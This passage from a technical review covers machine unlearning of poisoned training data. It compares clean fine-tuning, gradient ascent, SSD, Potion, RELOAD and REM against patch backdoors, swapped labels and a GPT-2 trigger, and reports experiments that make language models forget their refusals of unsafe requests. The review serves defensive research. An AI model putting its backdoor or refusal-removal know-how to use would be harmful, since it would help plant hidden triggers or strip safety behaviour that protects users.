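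The difference between the two models' weights here is (−½, ½), which is perpendicular to (1, 1). Whenever the poisoned and retrained models both fit every retained example, they make the same predictions on those examples, so the difference between their weights is perpendicular to every retained input. This is true whether or not the forgotten examples are poisoned.

Fine-tuning can also fail to remove the influence of ordinary data from a deep network. Ding and colleagues tried to make a CIFAR-10 classifier forget one class by fine-tuning it on the other nine. Afterward it misclassified only 8.36% of the pictures from that class, while a network retrained from scratch without them misclassified all of them.

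Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2025) extend the point beyond linear models in *Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization*. In their analysis, a model with too few weights to fit all its data has a single best set of weights for the retained examples, so unlearning can sensibly be defined as finding that set. But if a model fits all its data, many sets of weights are equally good for the retained examples, and the original weights are already one of them. They prove that for such a model, any update built from loss gradients at the original weights changes the weights only by whatever noise is added.

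The proof requires a loss that reaches its minimum when the model fits an example exactly. The usual loss for classifiers, −log p, approaches zero but never reaches it, so a ResNet's gradients on the clean data become very small but not zero.

### How distance and direction are connected

A poisoned example that differs from all the clean ones can also move the weights a long way, because little in the clean data resists the move. Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026), in *Loss is Not Behavior*, make this precise for linear regression with a penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖² on large weights. They define a matrix

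H_R = (1/n) Σ x_i x_iᵀ + λI,

where the sum runs over the retained examples, n now counts all the training examples and I is the identity matrix. H_R measures how firmly the retained data and the penalty together hold the weights in each direction. For one forgotten input x, the quantity k = xᵀH_R⁻¹x, which they call its self-leverage, measures how distinctive that input is given the retained data. The retrained model's error on the forgotten example is 1 + k/n times the original model's error.

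In the first two-weight example, take λ = 0.0005. The retained input does not constrain the second weight, so k = 1/0.0005 = 2,000 for the poisoned input. The error on the poisoned input is about 0.001 for the original model and 1 for the retrained model, a 1,001-fold increase. If the forgotten input had instead been a second copy of the retained input, k would be about 2 and the error would only double, from 0.0005 to 0.001.

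The same property can explain both why a shift is large and why the clean data only weakly counteracts it, so the two hypotheses partly describe one cause. However, Zhao and colleagues tested their formulas on ordinary data, not poison. In their experiments on small image models, they also produced the "retrained" reference by continuing to train the original model on the retained data, so those experiments can't show whether such training removes what retraining from scratch would remove.

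### Would weight decay help?

Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step, including weights that the clean data does not use. Here it is equivalent to the penalty that makes the best set of weights unique in Zhao and colleagues' regression. In the two-weight example, the second weight would eventually fall to zero.

Weight decay would take a very long time to shrink a weight that nothing else changes at GD's reported settings (step size 0.001, weight decay 0.0005, momentum 0.9). Without momentum, each step multiplies the weight by 1 − 0.001 × 0.0005, reducing it by one part in two million, so halving it takes ln 2 / 0.0000005 steps, or about 1.4 million. Momentum carries nine-tenths of each step over into the next, which makes the decay about ten times faster and cuts the number of steps to about 140,000.

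If each batch held 128 pictures, ten epochs would take just under 3,900 steps, and the weight would shrink by about 2%. Halving the weight would take around 360 epochs, more than three times the length of the original training.

With a step size of 0.1, a common starting value when training such networks, the weight would halve in fewer than four epochs, so some of GD's failure may come from its small steps. Sepahvand and colleagues tuned the step size and found that fine-tuning could make a network forget clean pictures. The calculation is only a rough guide to a ResNet, because its normalisation layers cancel any uniform shrinking of the weights that feed into them.

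Block and colleagues propose a more direct method. They look for the change that makes the weights as small as possible while keeping the model's outputs on the retained data the same, to a first approximation. In the two-weight example, this takes (1, 1) straight to (1, 0) without using the poisoned input. The method matches retraining only if retraining would produce the smallest weights that fit the data. Linear regression started from zero does this, but a deep network may not.

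### Testing the direction hypothesis

Pawelczyk and colleagues tested their second hypothesis on 10,000 synthetic inputs with 1,000 components each. The first 50 components had a variance of 1, and the other 950 had a variance of 0.0001. One linear rule produced the labels for the first 5,000 inputs, and a second rule, perpendicular to the first, produced the labels for the rest. They then created 1,000 poisoned examples with gradient canceling, the indiscriminate attack.

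Researchers trained a linear regression with and without the poison to find the shift in weights that unlearning has to make. They then compared the direction of that shift with that of the gradients from batches of clean examples. The cosine of the angle between the two was small, so clean training pushed the weights almost at right angles to the required shift.

For comparison, they repeated the test with 3,200 clean examples as the forget set, a number they chose because it moved the weights as far as the 1,000 poisoned ones. They call these clean examples random, but all of them came from the half labelled by the second rule. Removing them leaves 5,000 examples of the first rule and 1,800 of the second, so gradients from the remaining data clearly favour the first rule, which makes this forget set easier to unlearn. A random sample from the whole dataset would have kept the two rules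 in balance, and the gradients would not have favoured either one.

The experiment also differs from the linear derivation it seems to illustrate. With about 10,000 random inputs and only 1,000 dimensions, the clean inputs span the whole space, so clean training can eventually correct an error in any direction. But for an error of the same size, the gradient from the clean data is 10,000 times weaker along the 950 low-variance directions than along the other 50. At a step size of 1, an error along one of those 50 disappears almost at once, while an error along a low-variance direction takes about 6,900 steps to halve. If the poison's shift lies mostly along the low-variance directions, clean training would correct it slowly, and how much remains would depend on the size of the budget.

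The regression itself seems not to have finished training. Its labels follow two conflicting rules, so even the best fit leaves large errors, which add noise to the weights that the data only weakly constrain. A rough calculation suggests that the exact best fits with and without the 3,200 clean examples would differ by several hundred in total absolute weight. Pawelczyk and colleagues report a shift of about 3.3 for the poison and matched the clean examples to that shift. They either stopped training early or used a penalty they do not mention.

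### The wrong poison for the test

The hypothesis is meant to explain why clean training fails, but the regression used indiscriminate poison, and GD largely repaired the damage from that kind of poison in the ResNet. If the shift in the ResNet had been perpendicular to the clean gradients, GD should have repaired none of that damage.

The results may be compatible because many different sets of weights classify CIFAR-10 well. GD may have reached one of them without coming any closer to the retrained model. The network would then be accurate again but still carry some of the poison's influence. Pawelczyk and colleagues measured only test accuracy for this attack, so their results can't confirm or exclude this.

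The linear derivation also supports a simpler account. GD corrects only errors on clean data, and of the four kinds of poison, only the indiscriminate kind causes many such errors. This account predicts where GD succeeds and fails without assuming that poison always moves the weights in a special direction. But it is still an inference from that pattern, because the regression did not include the other three kinds of poison, which the account is meant to explain.

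### Evidence from deep networks

The best test in a deep network comes from Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks*. They trained a ResNet-18 for ten epochs on CIFAR-10 data with a patch-trigger backdoor, then for 100 epochs on clean data only. During the clean training, accuracy on ordinary pictures rose from 73% to 91%, but the trigger worked 100% of the time both before and after.

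The clean phase lasted ten times as long as the poisoned one, whereas in Pawelczyk and colleagues' experiments it lasted one-tenth as long, so too little computation cannot explain the result. Vanishing gradients cannot explain it either, because the network was still learning a great deal from the clean pictures. None of what it learned weakened the backdoor. This evidence favours the direction hypothesis, at least for a simple patch trigger.

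Zhang and colleagues also measured the angle between the backdoor's gradients and the clean ones. It was about 71 degrees after the first phase and 73 after the second. They treat around 70 degrees as effectively perpendicular in a deep network, but the cosine of 73 degrees is 0.29, which is not negligible over 100 epochs. The sign of the cosine may matter more than its size. If both are gradients of losses, an angle below 90 degrees means that a small gradient step on the clean loss also slightly lowers the backdoor's loss, so clean training would slightly reinforce the backdoor rather than just fail to remove it.

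They add a theorem that a backdoor survives clean training unchanged if every clean update is perpendicular to the backdoor's gradients. The theorem relies on a linear approximation of the network, under which the conclusion follows almost immediately from the assumption. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of approximation to work out what successful removal requires. The updates must point directly opposite to the shift that the backdoor caused, and perpendicular to what the network learned from clean data. GD's updates come from clean data alone, so nothing steers them to reverse the backdoor's shift. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the clean and backdoor directions overlap considerably for some attacks.

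Zhang and colleagues' survey of 14 attacks and 12 defences found that existing defences are particularly weak against attacks whose gradients overlap more with the clean ones, although overlap might be expected to make a backdoor easier to remove by clean training. For instance, changing a patch attack to increase this overlap made it harder to remove with Neural Attention Distillation, a defence that relies on clean data. Many of the other defences work by separating backdoor features from clean ones, so overlap would weaken them for a different reason. Still, the angle between gradients is evidently not a reliable guide to how easily a backdoor can be removed.

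In other experiments, too, clean training often fails to remove the backdoor, but not always. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) suggests why. It followed networks with four different backdoors through fine-tuning on all the available clean data and found that they often stayed in a "backdoor region" where the loss on triggered examples remains low. *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2023) reports that ordinary fine-tuning does not work well against several advanced backdoors but weakens some others, so clean gradients can affect a backdoor.

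NGD's partial success against Gaussian poison does not fit the linear picture either. In the two-weight example, noise would make the second weight wander around 1 without pulling it towards 0. At the larger of the two noise levels Pawelczyk and colleagues tried, the weight would typically move less than 0.001 in ten epochs. Yet in the ResNet, NGD removed most of the trace that GD left in place. The Gaussian trace must be more fragile than a weight that clean data does not affect, perhaps because it depends on many weights at once.

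A weaker form of the direction hypothesis therefore remains plausible: when a poisoned network already handles clean data well, further clean training may push it little or not at all away from the poison. There is direct evidence of this for patch backdoors. GD's failures on targeted and Gaussian poison are consistent with it, but none of these studies compared the direction of the clean gradients with the direction of the shift those poisons cause. Pawelczyk and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that complete unlearning must use gradients from the poisoned examples. The two-weight example shows that this is too strong, since both weight decay and Block and colleagues' method reach the retrained weights without those gradients.

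## Why does training against the poisoned examples not undo them?

Gradient ascent (GA), NegGrad+ and SCRUB all use the gradients of the poisoned examples, but none of them restored a poisoned image classifier to the level of a retrained model. After the targeted attack, GA lowered the poisoned classifier's accuracy by more than ten points. These gradients reach weights that clean training does not change, so they should indicate which weights to change and in what direction, but they do not indicate how far to change them.

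### Ascent with two weights

In the first two-weight example, the owner wants to change the weights from (1, 1) to (1, 0). GA on the poisoned input (0, 1), labeled 1, changes only the second weight, w₂, which is the one that should fall.

With the loss ½(w₂ − 1)², each step of ascent is

w₂ ← w₂ + η(w₂ − 1).

At w₂ = 1 the model fits the poisoned example perfectly, so the gradient is zero. Gradient ascent therefore does not change the model, although the whole effect of the poison is still there.

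Training usually stops a little short of a perfect fit. Suppose it stopped at w₂ = 0.9 and the owner uses a step size of 0.5. Each step then multiplies the distance between w₂ and 1 by 1.5.

| Step | 0 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second weight | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.49 | 0.24 | −0.14 | −1.56 | −4.77 |

The weight passes the correct value, 0, between steps 5 and 6, when it is moving about ten times as fast as at the start. By step 10 it is about −4.8, so adding the trigger to the clean input makes the model predict about −3.8. With the trigger, the model predicted 1.9 before unlearning, and a retrained model predicts 1. The trigger therefore has more influence than before, in the opposite direction. The prediction on the clean input stays at 1 throughout, so testing on clean data would not reveal the problem.

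If training had stopped at 1.1 instead, ascent would have raised the weight, to about 6.8 after ten steps. This happens because the squared loss penalizes errors on either side of the label equally. With the usual loss for classifiers, −log p, ascent always lowers the probability of the label, but the gradients are still tiny on well-learned examples and become large as ascent proceeds. In a two-class logistic regression with a second weight of 5, the model gives the poisoned label a probability of 99.3% and the gradient is about 0.007. When the weight passes 0, the gradient is 0.5, about 75 times as large.

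Clean training afterwards does not correct a badly timed stop. Take the version of the example in which the clean input is (1, 1), the poisoned model is (0, 1) and the retrained model is (½, ½). Suppose ascent lowers the second weight to some value s, and the owner then trains on the clean input until the model fits it. Clean training raises both weights equally, so the model ends at

((1 − s)/2, (1 + s)/2).

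Only stopping at s = 0 gives the retrained model. Stopping at s = ½ leads to (¼, ¾), and stopping at s = −1 leads to (1, 0). All these models predict the clean label correctly. The two kinds of gradient together can reach the retrained weights, but the owner has to know the s at which to stop and can't learn it from the clean data.

### Descending and ascending at once

NegGrad+ trains on the clean data and against the poisoned data at the same time, which might seem to solve the stopping problem because the two forces could balance. In *Loss is Not Behavior*, Zhao and colleagues work out where they balance in linear regression with weight decay. The method minimises the clean loss minus ρ times the loss on the forget set. For a single forgotten example with self-leverage k among n training examples,

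final prediction − retrained prediction = e · s/(1 − s), where s = ρk/n.

Here e is the retrained model's error on the forgotten example (its prediction minus the label). If s is 1 or more, training never reaches an equilibrium and the weights grow without limit.

In the first two-weight example with a weight decay of 0.0005, k is 2,000, n is 2 and e is −1. The retrained model predicts 0 for the poisoned input. The combined method's prediction settles at −0.11 when ρ = 0.0001, at −1 when ρ = 0.0005 and at −9 when ρ = 0.0009. It does not settle when ρ is 0.001 or more. The method reaches the retrained model only if ρ = 0, which is ordinary clean training with weight decay. The ascent term can speed up early progress towards the retrained model, but it also changes where the method settles.

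In NegGrad+, Pawelczyk and colleagues weighted each poisoned picture about one-fifteenth as much as a clean one, a ρ of about 0.066. Zhao and colleagues derived a rule for keeping s at 0.3, which gave an average ρ of about 0.001 for random forget sets in their small network. The two networks are too different for this comparison to show that NegGrad+ exceeded the limit. But distinctive inputs have a large k, so the formula is consistent with NegGrad+'s collapse on the extreme pictures of the indiscriminate attack.

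GA has no clean-data term to limit how far it moves the model. Zhao and colleagues searched for the points where each method's objective levels off, starting from the retrained model itself and using a small ascent weight. The KL divergence between the outputs at these points and the retrained model's outputs was at most 0.00001 for methods that include clean data, compared with 0.7 to 3 for GA and a related method without clean data.

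### A comparison with 100 retrained models

These formulas describe the model a method produces if it runs to completion. In practice, owners stop early, and stopping at the right point might still produce a model close to the retrained one. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues, 2025) tested how often that happens with a ResNet-9, a smaller relative of ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10.

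They used nine forget sets of 10 to 500 pictures. They tried 35 combinations of step size and duration for gradient ascent, and 48 settings for a method that alternates ascent on the forget set with descent on the retain set. For every setting, they produced 100 unlearned models and compared them with 100 retrained ones using the margin, which measures how strongly a model favours one class over the others. For each picture, they computed the KL divergence between the two groups' margins, and they reported the 95th percentile across pictures. A score of zero means the groups are indistinguishable.

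Most runs either left the model almost unchanged or broke it. The result also depended on the forget set.

- With pictures that had a strong, shared influence on the model's predictions, no run showed any sign of unlearning.
- With random pictures, some GA runs moved the forget set closer to the retrained models but considerably damaged the rest of the model.
- With another influential group, some runs of the alternating method succeeded without breaking the model. They used about 25% of the computation of retraining to forget 0.2% of the data.

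SCRUB mostly stayed close to the original model. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues found some gradient ascent runs that seemed to forget ten random pictures without harming the model. They call this an illusion because they could identify these runs only by comparing them with retrained models, and an owner who had those models would not need unlearning. Different pictures also reach the retrained models' level at different times, so no single stopping point suits them all.

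They attribute the failures to statistical dependence between the forget and retain sets. For a random forget set of m examples, they bound the probability that a retrained model's accuracy on it differs from its test accuracy by ε or more. The bound is

2 exp(−2mε²).

For a forget set of 500 pictures, the chance that a model retrained without them scores at least ten percentage points lower on them than on the test set is less than one in 10,000. A method that drives accuracy on the forget set far below test accuracy is therefore almost certainly moving the model away from the retrained one.

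An analysis of logistic regression shows that training against the forgotten examples can damage a model that needed no change. Suppose every example pushes a single weight in the same direction, so the forgotten examples are effectively copies of retained ones. With an exponential loss and a weight decay of 0.01, the original and retrained models both have a weight of 3.39, because removing some of the copies does not change the average loss. But if the owner gives the average forget loss the same importance as the average retain loss, descent on the retain loss and ascent on the forget loss cancel, and weight decay pulls the weight to 0.

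This example depends heavily on the equal weighting. With the 0.999 to 0.001 weighting that Pawelczyk and colleagues used for NegGrad+, the weight would move by less than 0.002. The example helps explain failures of strong ascent, but not why NegGrad+ left targeted poison in place.

Another of their examples shows how ascent can do damage that later clean training does not repair. A small nonlinear classifier has 14 training points, four of them at the same position, and the owner wants it to forget two of those four. Retraining without those two keeps the original decision boundary, which classifies 11 of the remaining 12 points correctly. If ascent and descent are weighted equally, ascent on the two forgotten points cancels descent on the two that should stay, as if all four had been removed. The classifier then moves to a boundary that classifies only 10 of the 12 correctly. That boundary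 is a local minimum of the loss, so further gradient descent on the clean points can leave the classifier stuck there.

### Would a target loss solve the problem?

An owner could try stopping gradient ascent when the loss on the forget set reaches the value expected of a retrained model. This works in the two-weight example, because a loss of 0.5 corresponds to w₂ = 0 if w₂ started below 1. In a network with millions of weights, many models share the same loss, so reaching the expected value does not guarantee that the model matches a retrained one.

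Zhao and colleagues demonstrated this by making a small network forget all examples of one digit in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. After each of four methods, the network no longer recognised the digit, and its average loss on those examples was nearly the same, between 4.37 and 4.40. But the typical difference between its outputs on those pictures and the retrained model's ranged from 0.009 to 0.509, depending on the method.

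SimNPO, a simplified version of NPO, produced the closest match. At the settings used, it reduced the weight of the forgotten examples to about one ten-thousandth, so it effectively trained only on the retained digits. The comparison favours such a method because Zhao and colleagues made their reference model by further training on the same digits, but the method that used the least ascent still gave the best result.

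GA did fairly well in another of their tests. They tuned it until its loss on 200 randomly chosen digits matched the retrained model's. It then classified 95.8% of the forgotten digits correctly, compared with 94.0% for the retrained model, and lost only half a point of test accuracy. This suggests that knowing the target removes much of the difficulty, at least for ordinary data. But a method can do very little on MNIST and still look successful. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues found that original and retrained models barely differ on random forget sets from MNIST, because so many of the digits are near-duplicates.

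Owners without a retrained model need another rule for choosing settings. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel and colleagues averaged accuracy on held-out data with the share of known poisoned pictures whose predicted class had changed. This rule makes sense if the poisoned pictures have false labels, but in targeted poisoning the labels are true, so it would reward a method for making new mistakes. The "rewinding" step in SCRUB, which aims for the error rate on new pictures of the same kind, would suit that attack better, though it matches only that error rate.

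### The order of training

The right stopping point also depends on the model's history. In the two-weight example, suppose two training runs on the same data end with second weights of 0.90 and 0.95. Ascent multiplies the difference between them by 1.5 at every step, so it grows from 0.05 to about 2.9 after ten steps. When the first model's second weight passes 0, the other model's is still at 0.5, so no fixed number of steps is right for both.

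Yu and colleagues' theorem about models trained in opposite orders generalizes this. It assumes linear regression with more weights than examples, data from continuous distributions, and two training stages that each keep the weights close to their values at the start of that stage. Under these assumptions, the two models can't both match the retrained model after enough steps of GA, though a short run might still bring both close to it. The theorem doesn't cover methods that also train on the retain set, such as NegGrad+ and SCRUB.

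Their experiments on language models show that the order of training stages can matter within a single epoch of unlearning. They fine-tuned five Llama and Qwen models (about 1 to 14 billion parameters) in four stages: instruction following, facts about fictitious authors, mathematics, and refusal of unsafe requests. They varied the refusal stage's position from first to last across runs, then used GA, NPO or SimNPO to make each model forget the refusals. The forget score is the resulting fall in the average log probability of refusal phrases.

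For the 1-billion-parameter Llama under GA, the score was 7.893 when the refusals came first in training and 0.178 when they came last. These scores are in natural logarithms, so the probability of the refusals typically fell by a factor of about 2,700 in the first case and 1.2 in the second. Yu and colleagues call this the recency effect, meaning that a model is slowest to forget what it has just learned. The last position gave the lowest score in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method, although the paper's text mentions only one exception. In the largest Qwen model, GA and NPO even made the refusals more likely when they had come last.

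A smaller experiment suggests that training order also affects how far forgetting generalises. Yu and colleagues taught a 3-billion-parameter Llama two ways of agreeing to each of 40 unsafe requests, plus a refusal, in all six possible orders. They then applied GA to one way of agreeing, the target. In the two orders where the model had learned the target first, the other way of agreeing also became less likely than the refusal. In the remaining four, only the target became unlikely. GA may therefore work poorly for an owner who finds poison soon after training on it, because the model could forget the known examples but keep the general rule.

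### A wrong label does not identify the right one

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so learning that a picture is "not class zero" leaves nine possibilities. A classifier computes a score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities. Gradient ascent on −log p, where p is the labelled class's probability, lowers the labelled class's score and raises each other class's score in proportion to its own current probability.

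Suppose a backdoored network is shown a truck with the white patch and gives class zero a probability of 98%, "ship" 1.5% and "truck" 0.5%. Gradient ascent pushes "ship" up three times as hard as "truck", so with enough ascent the network is likely to classify the picture as a ship. Ascent restores the right answer only if the poisoned network already ranked it second. Earlier results fit this account. Gradient ascent moved a trigger's effect from one class to another in the text classifiers of *Don't Shift the Trigger*, and it replaced most of the false facts in *RESTOR* with different false answers.

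With only two classes, lowering the probability of one raises the probability of the other. Goel and colleagues tested the two-class case on PCam, a set of lymph-node tissue images in which the task is to detect cancer that has spread. They put the same white-patch backdoor they had used on CIFAR-10 into 1% of the training images. SCRUB had performed poorly against that backdoor on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but it did markedly better on PCam, even when the developer had found only part of the poison. Goel and colleagues had predicted this improvement from the number of classes, which makes their explanation more convincing than one devised after seeing the result. However, PCam also contains a different kind of image, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of classes.

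Training the model away from a poisoned example's label can also correct it only if the attacker changed that label. If a triggered image already belonged to class zero, its label is correct, and training the model away from that label produces an error.

The film reviews given to GPT-2 also have two labels, yet GA failed to remove the "Disney" backdoor, probably because GPT-2 chooses from 50,257 tokens. Making "negative" less likely does not force the model to write "positive", because the probability can go to any other token.

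### Which findings carry over to poison

The experiments in these three studies did not use poisoned forget sets. In 2025, Mavrothalassitis and colleagues removed ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures, and Yu and colleagues removed refusals and other text that they had deliberately taught the models. Zhao and colleagues used ordinary data in their 2026 experiments. All these findings apply to poison only where the reasoning behind them does not depend on the forgotten examples being unpoisoned.

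Gradient ascent also has no stopping point when the labels are false, since the two-weight derivation uses only the fact that ascent keeps raising the loss, which is true for any label. The models would also diverge, at least in linear regression. There, the labels cancel when one model's update is subtracted from the other's, so the gap between the models would grow exactly as it does with true labels.

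In Zhao and colleagues' formula, the labels affect the result only through e, the retrained model's error on the forgotten examples. The retrained model disagrees with most of a backdoor's false labels, so e is large and the combined method ends further from the retrained model for the same s. For correctly labelled poison, e is usually small. An overshoot may matter less to someone removing a backdoor, since it makes the attacker's label even less likely, but the trigger would still influence the model.

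The explanation based on dependence applies less well to poisoned data. The logistic-regression result assumes that forgotten and retained examples push the weights in the same direction. This is plausible for targeted and Gaussian poison, because those images keep their correct labels and look much like clean ones. GA on them counteracts training on the clean data, which is consistent with the large loss of accuracy in both cases. But for the features they share, a backdoor example such as a truck labelled as class zero pushes the weights in the opposite direction from clean trucks. Ascent on that example pushes those weights the same way as clean training, so dependence between the forgotten and retained sets might even help remove a backdoor.

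The recency effect is the hardest to apply to poisoning, because Yu and colleagues taught the forget set in a separate stage, whereas Pawelczyk and colleagues mixed the poison with clean data throughout training. Pawelczyk's models had no later clean stage before unlearning, so they most resemble the models that learned the refusals last. If the effect holds for mixed data, it would help explain why gradient ascent did so little to the backdoor in GPT-2, but nobody has tested this with poison.

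## Which known poisons can approximate methods remove?

Approximate methods can remove at least one common poison from image classifiers, the backdoor triggered by a small patch. The best result so far reduced accuracy by only about one percentage point. Pawelczyk and colleagues did not test this kind of backdoor on images. Some methods that remove these backdoors fail on swapped labels, and the evidence on targeted poison is conflicting.

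### Backdoors with a patch as the trigger

Goel and colleagues trained a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 with their white-patch backdoor added to 500 of the training pictures. After unlearning, they measured how often the model correctly labeled new pictures with the patch. This is stricter than counting how often the trigger fails, because labeling a patched truck as a ship counts as an error even if "ship" is not the backdoor's target label.

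With all 500 poisoned pictures identified, retraining gave the best result, as expected. The approximate methods differed widely:

- SSD, which shrinks weights that matter much more for the forget set than for other data, removed the backdoor. It did so even with only 50 of the 500 pictures identified.
- SCRUB removed it only when the developer had found most of the poison, and only at particular settings.
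- GD on the clean pictures, applied to every layer, did worse than SCRUB.
- Bad Teacher, which trains the model to copy a randomly initialised network on the forget set, did poorly. Random answers are no closer to the true labels than the attacker's label is.

After SSD, the model also classified the poisoned training pictures correctly, although SSD never trained it on their true labels. Presumably, once SSD has broken the link between the patch and class zero, the model relies on the rest of the picture.

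However, SSD greatly reduced accuracy on pictures without the patch. Accuracy fell from 90.52% by an average of 8.94 points across ten cases in which the developer had found between 10% and 100% of the poison. Goel and colleagues found that the loss hardly depended on how much of the poison had been found. On CIFAR-100, with a much larger network, SSD lost 3.25 points. The other methods slightly improved accuracy on both datasets.

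Much of SSD's loss was avoidable. *Potion* (Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup, 2024) repeated the experiment with 100, 500 and 1,000 poisoned pictures on both datasets. The table gives the average results when every poisoned picture was identified. The middle column shows accuracy on patched pictures as a percentage of a cleanly retrained model's.

| | Accuracy on patched pictures, relative to retraining | Change in ordinary accuracy (points) |
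|---|---|---|
| Poisoned model | 18.24 | 0 |
| SSD, tuned by Goel and colleagues' rule | 85.89 | −4.07 |
| SSD, tuned by Potion's search | 91.95 | −2.32 |
| Potion | 94.50 | −1.19 |
| Retraining | 99.99 | +0.19 |

Potion changes SSD in two ways. The first is a different measure of how much a weight matters. If f(x) is the list of scores that the network computes for picture x, the importance of weight i is

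the average over pictures of |∂‖f(x)‖ / ∂θ_i|,

where ‖f(x)‖ is the length of that list as a vector. An earlier variant of SSD used the squared length. The derivative of ‖f‖² is 2‖f‖ times the derivative of ‖f‖, so squaring gives extra weight to pictures with large scores and produces more extreme values. Extreme values are dangerous because SSD divides one importance by another. If a weight's importance for the clean data comes out at 0.0001 when it should be 0.001, its ratio is ten times too high, and SSD may shrink a weight that the clean data needs.

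The second change is a search for the right threshold. Potion starts by changing few weights and gradually changes more. It stops when the network's accuracy on the known poison, scored against the attacker's labels, falls to 20% of its original level. The two SSD rows use the same importance measure and differ only in whether they use this search, which removed more of the backdoor and nearly halved the loss of accuracy.

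On CIFAR-10 with 500 poisoned images, Potion took about 11 seconds, including the search, compared with 141 seconds for retraining. That is 8% of the retraining time, so it would meet the 10% limit that Pawelczyk and colleagues set.

Some triggers are harder to remove than others. Schoepf and colleagues also poisoned a vision transformer, a different type of network, on a ten-class subset of the ImageNet photographs. After Potion, accuracy on triggered pictures reached 97% of the retrained level for the fixed patch and 98% for a patch in a random corner, but only 81% for a faint wave pattern over the whole picture. These figures average over cases in which the developer had found 10% to 100% of the poison, so the results could be better when all of it is known. The researchers suggest that the wave is harder to remove because it is more entangled with the picture. If so, the network probably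 recognises the wave with weights it also uses for clean pictures.

Approximate methods can also remove larger backdoors. *MUBox*, a comparison of 23 unlearning methods, includes a backdoor made by adding a four-by-four-pixel patch to 5,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, a tenth of the training set. Most of the methods tested, including SCRUB and SSD, brought the trigger's success rate down to a low level and kept accuracy on clean pictures high. The best possible success rate is about 10%, because a tenth of the test pictures really belong to class zero. Of the five exceptions, one made the classifier label every picture as class zero, and another left the trigger working about 35% of the time.

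One of the successful methods in MUBox trains on clean data with an ℓ1 penalty, which moves every weight toward 0 by the same small amount at each step. Like weight decay, this penalty would bring the unused second weight in the first two-weight example to 0 without using the poisoned input.

MUBox also reports that a method based on second derivatives of the loss removed the backdoor, but this result is harder to believe because the method left the classifier almost unchanged in most of the other tests. When it was used to forget an entire class, for example, the classifier still recognised every training picture in that class. It is unclear why the same method would remove a backdoor.

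RELOAD, a method by Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning*, removes a patch backdoor without storing the poisoned pictures. At the end of training, the owner saves the gradient of the total loss on the full dataset. The total loss is a sum over examples, so

∇L(forget set) = ∇L(full dataset) − ∇L(retain set),

and the owner can recover the forget set's gradient after deleting the pictures. RELOAD takes one step of gradient ascent with it, resets a selected group of weights to fresh starting values, and trains on the retain set until the loss stops improving. With 100 poisoned CIFAR-10 pictures, it restored high accuracy on the affected pictures whether the developer had identified 10% of the poison or all of it.

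RELOAD's rule for choosing which weights to reset is questionable. It picks weights for which the forget set's gradient is small compared with the full dataset's, on the grounds that training has already fitted them to the forget set. But a weight that has no effect on the forget set also has a gradient of zero there. SSD does the opposite and selects weights that matter much more to the forget set than to the full dataset. RELOAD may therefore work largely because it retrains part of the network, although Newatia and colleagues report that every step contributed when they removed the steps one at a time. They also found that Bad Teacher did better than RELOAD on CIFAR-100, using much more computation. That conflicts with Bad Teacher's poor results in Goel and colleagues' tests.

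### Swapped labels

SSD brought no improvement when Goel and colleagues swapped labels instead of adding a patch. They labeled half the cats in CIFAR-10 as dogs and half the dogs as cats, which changed 10% of the training labels. Retraining became steadily more accurate as the developer found more of the false labels. GD did better than SCRUB, although SCRUB had done better against the backdoor.

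To explain SSD's opposite results, Goel and colleagues computed the importance ratios that SSD uses to select weights. A few weights had ratios as high as about 800 for the backdoor, but none reached 200 for the swapped labels. A small number of weights apparently connect the patch to class zero, and SSD can shrink them without changing much else. The confusion between cats and dogs seems to be spread across many weights that the network also uses for correctly labelled pictures.

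In CIFAR-100, Goel and colleagues swapped the labels of 500 maple and oak pictures, the same number that carried the patch in the backdoor test. SSD still failed and lost 5.43 points of accuracy. The number of poisoned pictures therefore doesn't explain its failure on CIFAR-10, where the swapped labels covered ten times as many pictures as the patch did.

With half of each class mislabelled, the network also never learned to tell the two classes apart, and SSD can't teach it to.

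Mislabelled examples are easier to unlearn when there are fewer of them. *MUBox* swapped labels between five pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, mislabelling 2,500 or 5,000 pictures. Even with 5,000, nine-tenths of each class kept its correct label, so the network could learn what the class looks like and memorise the false labels as exceptions. In both cases, SCRUB and SalUn, which changes only the weights most sensitive to the forget set, restored accuracy and stopped the network from reproducing the false labels. SSD removed the false labels but reduced test accuracy.

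The ranking of the other methods changed with the number of swaps. The method with an ℓ1 penalty left many of the 2,500 false labels in place but achieved the best balance with 5,000. After boundary unlearning, which moves the network's decision boundaries, the network still gave almost all of the 5,000 false labels. MUBox does not explain these reversals, so a method's success at one level of poisoning is weak evidence of how it will perform at another.

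### How regular the corruption is

In the REM study, Schoepf and colleagues distinguish patches from wrong labels by their regularity. A corruption is regular if a model can learn it from some of the corrupted examples and apply it to the others. To measure this, they propose leaving out one corrupted example, training on different numbers of the rest, and checking how often the model predicts the omitted example's false label. Patch backdoors are highly regular, random labelling mistakes are not, and swaps between two classes fall in between.

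The regularity of the corruption helps predict which methods fail, even when the developer has all the corrupted data. Potion relies on the corruption being concentrated in a few weights, so it works on patches but badly damages the network when the false labels are random or swapped. Gradient ascent also did better on patches than on less regular corruptions.

REM is an attempt at one method for the whole range. It moves the corruption into spare neurons and then deletes them:

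1. Add new, untrained neurons throughout the network.
2. Apply NPO, the bounded alternative to gradient ascent, to the original neurons until accuracy on the known poison, scored against the false labels, drops below 20%.
3. Train the enlarged network on the full dataset, including the poison. All the known poisoned pictures pass through the same random subset of new neurons, while every other picture has its own subset. NPO continues on the original neurons, so the easiest place to relearn the poison is the shared subset.
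4. Delete the new neurons.

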